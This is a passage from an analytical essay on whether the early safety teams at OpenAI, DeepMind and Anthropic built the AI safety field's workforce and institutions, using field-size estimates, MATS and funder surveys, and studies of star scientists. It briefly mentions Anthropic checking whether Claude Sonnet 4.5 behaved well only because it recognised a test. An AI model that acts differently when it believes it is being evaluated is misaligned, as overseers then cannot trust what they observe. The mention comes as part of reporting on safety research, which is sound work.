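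Commercial demand helps a safety team survive but isn't essential. DeepMind's team spent years on research that no product needed, and it survived Leike's departure because it had a sponsor in Shane Legg and later a new leader in Rohin Shah. A successor with a powerful backer seems closer to essential, and the Superalignment team had lost that when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

This explanation is based on a handful of past cases, so it needs to be tested on a new one. The UK AI Security Institute, which lost Irving and part of its alignment team to Resolution this year, is now a test case. If the explanation is right, the institute's alignment research will depend more on who replaces Irving and how much ministers want the work than on the notes the departing staff left behind.

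### What other professions suggest

Researchers have studied the same question in a field where performance is easier to measure. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts, who advise investors, as they changed employers. The stars' performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or went to a weaker firm. Analysts who took teammates with them had no significant decline.

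Anthropic fits this pattern, because its founders moved as a group and kept working together. Leike also had former colleagues around him after 2024. Schulman joined Anthropic without a team and stayed about six months, though he could have left for many reasons. The parallel is loose, because an analyst's record is much easier to measure than a safety researcher's. Still, it suggests that some human capital belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and that an organisation that hires a famous researcher alone may get less than it expects.

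Other studies look at the places people left. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compares how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the bombing of the Second World War affected German-speaking universities. Losing 10 per cent of scientific staff caused a lasting fall in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of buildings and equipment caused a temporary fall of only 0.05. Losing a star scientist did far more damage than losing an ordinary one.

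That suggests people matter more than equipment, but the lesson applies poorly to AI, where computing power is expensive and managers can easily withhold it. Leike's team at OpenAI had plenty of talent and still struggled to get its experiments run.

The damage to colleagues may also be smaller than one would expect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found in *Superstar Extinction* that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and their output never recovered. The effect depended more on shared ideas than on working in the same place or being friends. According to Clarivate's summary of Waldinger's research, the dismissals did not visibly affect how much the remaining established scholars published, but younger scientists suffered badly.

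If AI safety is similar, Goh could keep doing good research after Olah left, and the departure mainly hurt people who would have joined OpenAI and learned from Olah there. In that case, the early teams' importance depends mainly on how many newcomers they taught who could not have learned the work elsewhere.

### How the field grew

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and by 2025 more than a thousand did. Stephen McAleese had estimated about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), he counted about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The total had grown by about 40 per cent a year, faster than technical research, which had doubled over the three years.

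These numbers are rough estimates. McAleese used an AI research tool to help find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. An academic researcher objected, and McAleese agreed, that this counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and so missed many university researchers.

The number of BlueDot Impact graduates working in AI safety is another reason to suspect that McAleese's total is too low. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses with a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. If McAleese's total were complete, nearly everyone in AI safety would be a BlueDot graduate. More likely, the field is larger than he thought, or BlueDot defines safety jobs more broadly.

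Even allowing for large errors, most people now in the field arrived after the early teams had broken up or changed. Part of the growth came from public interest in chatbots. The early teams contributed to those chatbots, but that is hardly the kind of influence the human-capital argument is about.

### Who recruited people and who trained them

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each could name four influences, without prompting. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the funder's grantmaking staff, reports that a quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 12 per cent named conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. None of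 the early laboratory teams is on the published list, which goes down to influences that only five people mentioned.

Coefficient Giving found some of the survey's respondents through organisations it funds, and people who knew who was asking may have thought of its grantees first. But these weaknesses are unlikely to have hidden a large influence from OpenAI or DeepMind, whose staff were among the sort of people surveyed.

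Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing came fourth, with 11 per cent. He founded MIRI, the centre of the theory-first camp, but his writing drew in more of these people than any of the laboratories that prioritised experiments.

Neel Nanda's account in the same post describes how outside groups drew him to AI safety and people from the early teams taught him to work on it. He came across the ideas as a teenager through fan fiction and then LessWrong, made friends in a student group at Cambridge, and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours that put him in touch with working researchers. He thought his internship at DeepMind did little for the world, but it convinced him that he could learn the job. Anthropic then hired him, and he found "a fantastic mentor in Chris Olah". From that point he was fairly sure to stay in the field.

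Many newcomers now learn the work without first working at a large laboratory. MATS began as a part-time project run by students at Stanford. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, according to MATS (2026). *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, its 2024 survey, found that 49 per cent of the alumni who replied were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent worked on capabilities. One respondent in five reported a further achievement, and several had started organisations. People are more likely to answer such a survey when things have gone well, and MATS treats the results of a later survey as an upper bound on its influence.

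Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came out of MATS. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research agenda and met its first employees while Evan Hubinger mentored him. Hubinger came from MIRI and Shah from Berkeley, so two of the most senior safety jobs in the industry went to people who first trained outside it.

Experienced people are still scarce. Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the staff. It had 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). If good evaluators were easy to train, salaries that high should have produced more of them by now. This somewhat supports the view that nobody would quickly have replaced the early teams' most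 experienced members, though an employer looking for staff has reasons to stress the shortage.

### What share of the leadership came from the early teams?

McAleese's list of technical organisations, which includes 620 people at active organisations, allows a rough estimate. The table first counts the staff of organisations that began as one of the early teams or were founded by a former member of one. It then adds the staff of two organisations where a former employee of one of the three laboratories had a leading scientific role.

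| Organisation | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Former OpenAI staff founded it |
| METR | 31 | Barnes came from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Continues DeepMind's early team |
| OpenAI | 15 | Continues OpenAI's safety work |
| Transluce | 15 | Steinhardt co-founded it |
| Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | 9 | Steinhardt leads it |
| Alignment Research Center | 4 | Christiano founded it |
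| Subtotal | 144 | 23 per cent of 620 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | Irving was chief scientist |
| Goodfire | 29 | Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, came from DeepMind |
| Total | 223 | 36 per cent of 620 |

McAleese's figures for the three large companies look low. If each had twice as many safety staff, the shares would rise to 32 and 44 per cent.

Counting leaders gives a similar answer. Anthropic, METR and the UK institute, three of the ten largest organisations on the list (30 per cent), each had a chief executive or chief scientist from the early teams in 2025. Including McGrath would raise the share to four in ten (40 per cent), although he worked at DeepMind rather than for one of the best-known safety leaders.

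The share among ordinary researchers is much smaller. In late 2025, Arb Research named 69 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Only five certainly belonged to the early groups: Olah, Leike, Amanda Askell, Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt. A few others at Google DeepMind may have arrived by 2020, so the true share is perhaps a tenth.

The three teams probably supplied about a third of the field's leaders and about a tenth of the safety researchers at the largest companies. A third is a lot for such small groups. But people who join a growing field early tend to end up leading it, whatever they learned there, and if these people hadn't been early, others would have been.

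The case that the early teams created the field's workforce is therefore weak, but the case that they created some of its main institutions is much better. Apollo, a new evaluator, started without them, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic starting without a group of people who had already trained GPT-3 together.

### Did they improve later safety work?

In research, people probably mattered most. People had spent years learning to read a network's activity, which let Anthropic's team check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well only because it recognised a test. METR gives outsiders a comparison between companies that no company had provided. DeepMind's team helped get monitoring into Gemini. Irving could check the wording of the Seoul commitments within days of joining the British government.

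Some of this was advice or persuasion, which fits a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* claiming that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. The commenter offered no evidence, and the claim is too strong for someone like Olah, but it fairly describes a good part of what Irving, Shah and Barnes have done since 2023. If it is broadly right, counting papers will understate what the early teams' members achieved and miss most of their failures.

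Those failures are mostly about restraint. Former members of the early teams have held senior positions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none of these companies has kept a costly public promise of restraint for long. Without these people, matters might be worse, since others might have run the same companies with smaller safety teams. Or there might be one fewer leading company and a slower race.

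The people behind these agendas added to what researchers know and what outsiders can find out, but it is much less certain whether they improved how companies behave when safety is expensive.

### Four objections

Even this qualified verdict may give the early teams too much credit for their members, because of selection effects. Being on those teams also helped people in ways other than learning. When MATS asked 123 alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common answer, but the answers about reputation and contacts together outnumbered it by more than two to one. A few years at OpenAI presumably helped a CV at least as much as MATS did.

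Selection is a better explanation for why these people were good at their jobs than for why they stayed in safety. Nanda nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, and he would probably have been good at that too. The early teams also brought future co-founders together, which would have been valuable even if they had learned nothing there. A proper test would compare the people these laboratories hired between 2016 and 2020 with those they nearly hired. The companies may still have the records, but nobody has published such a comparison.

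People and results are also hard to separate because people learned by producing results. Christiano's team could not have become skilled at collecting human judgments without training models on them, so it may be artificial to credit the skill and not the work that taught it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on safety can nearly double a person's lifetime impact. This multiplier argument also depends on results, because it holds only if the friend's work is useful, and recruiting more people is useful only if some of them eventually solve problems.

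Still, the people and the results sometimes mattered independently of each other. If Cammarata is right about neurons, Olah's group built years of research on a misreading of one circuit, yet its members learned skills later used to expose a misleading safety test. Conversely, companies train models with RLHF although most of their engineers never met anyone from Christiano's team. The early projects had to be real research to teach anything, but they did not have to be right or first.

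The most damaging objection is that the same skills made AI more powerful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that this effect should generally be small because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and adding people to a busy field has diminishing returns. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

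His argument works for most safety researchers, and the 1.4 per cent of MATS respondents working on capabilities is consistent with it. It does not work for the people who directed GPT-2 and GPT-3, who had few rivals at the time and were trying to go fast. Under the human-capital argument, the early teams deserve credit for Anthropic's safety research because their experience and working relationships were hard to replace. If so, it is also harder to say that someone else would soon have built GPT-3. It is consistent to discount both the credit and the blame, or to accept both, but anyone who credits the founders for the people and excuses them for the models needs to explain why only the people were hard to replace.

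Finally, a field that relies on one circle for its leaders may explore too few ideas. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Their answers varied, but common ones included that the field was too insular, lacked independent thought, and had contributed to a race by supporting the leading AI companies. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised.

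Evidence from biology suggests that dominant figures can keep others out of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while that person was alive.

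In AI safety, however, the early leaders argue with one another in public. Irving doubts Amodei's main approach, and Cammarata has attacked a theory he helped to create. Researchers' shared intellectual origins may also matter less than their shared employers and funders. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on adjusting existing models by optimising their output, mostly in the teams that prepare models for release. That is nearly as many as McAleese found in all of technical safety, though the two counts use different definitions. Companies would need people to do this work no matter who had founded the field.

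The newer training routes are not fully independent either. Coefficient Giving, which backed OpenAI in 2017, has funded MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, and its team for this kind of work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In its 2023 survey, 60 per cent of respondents named something the team was funding among their four main influences. A researcher can now enter the field without meeting anyone from the early laboratories, but it is harder to enter without help from Coefficient Giving.
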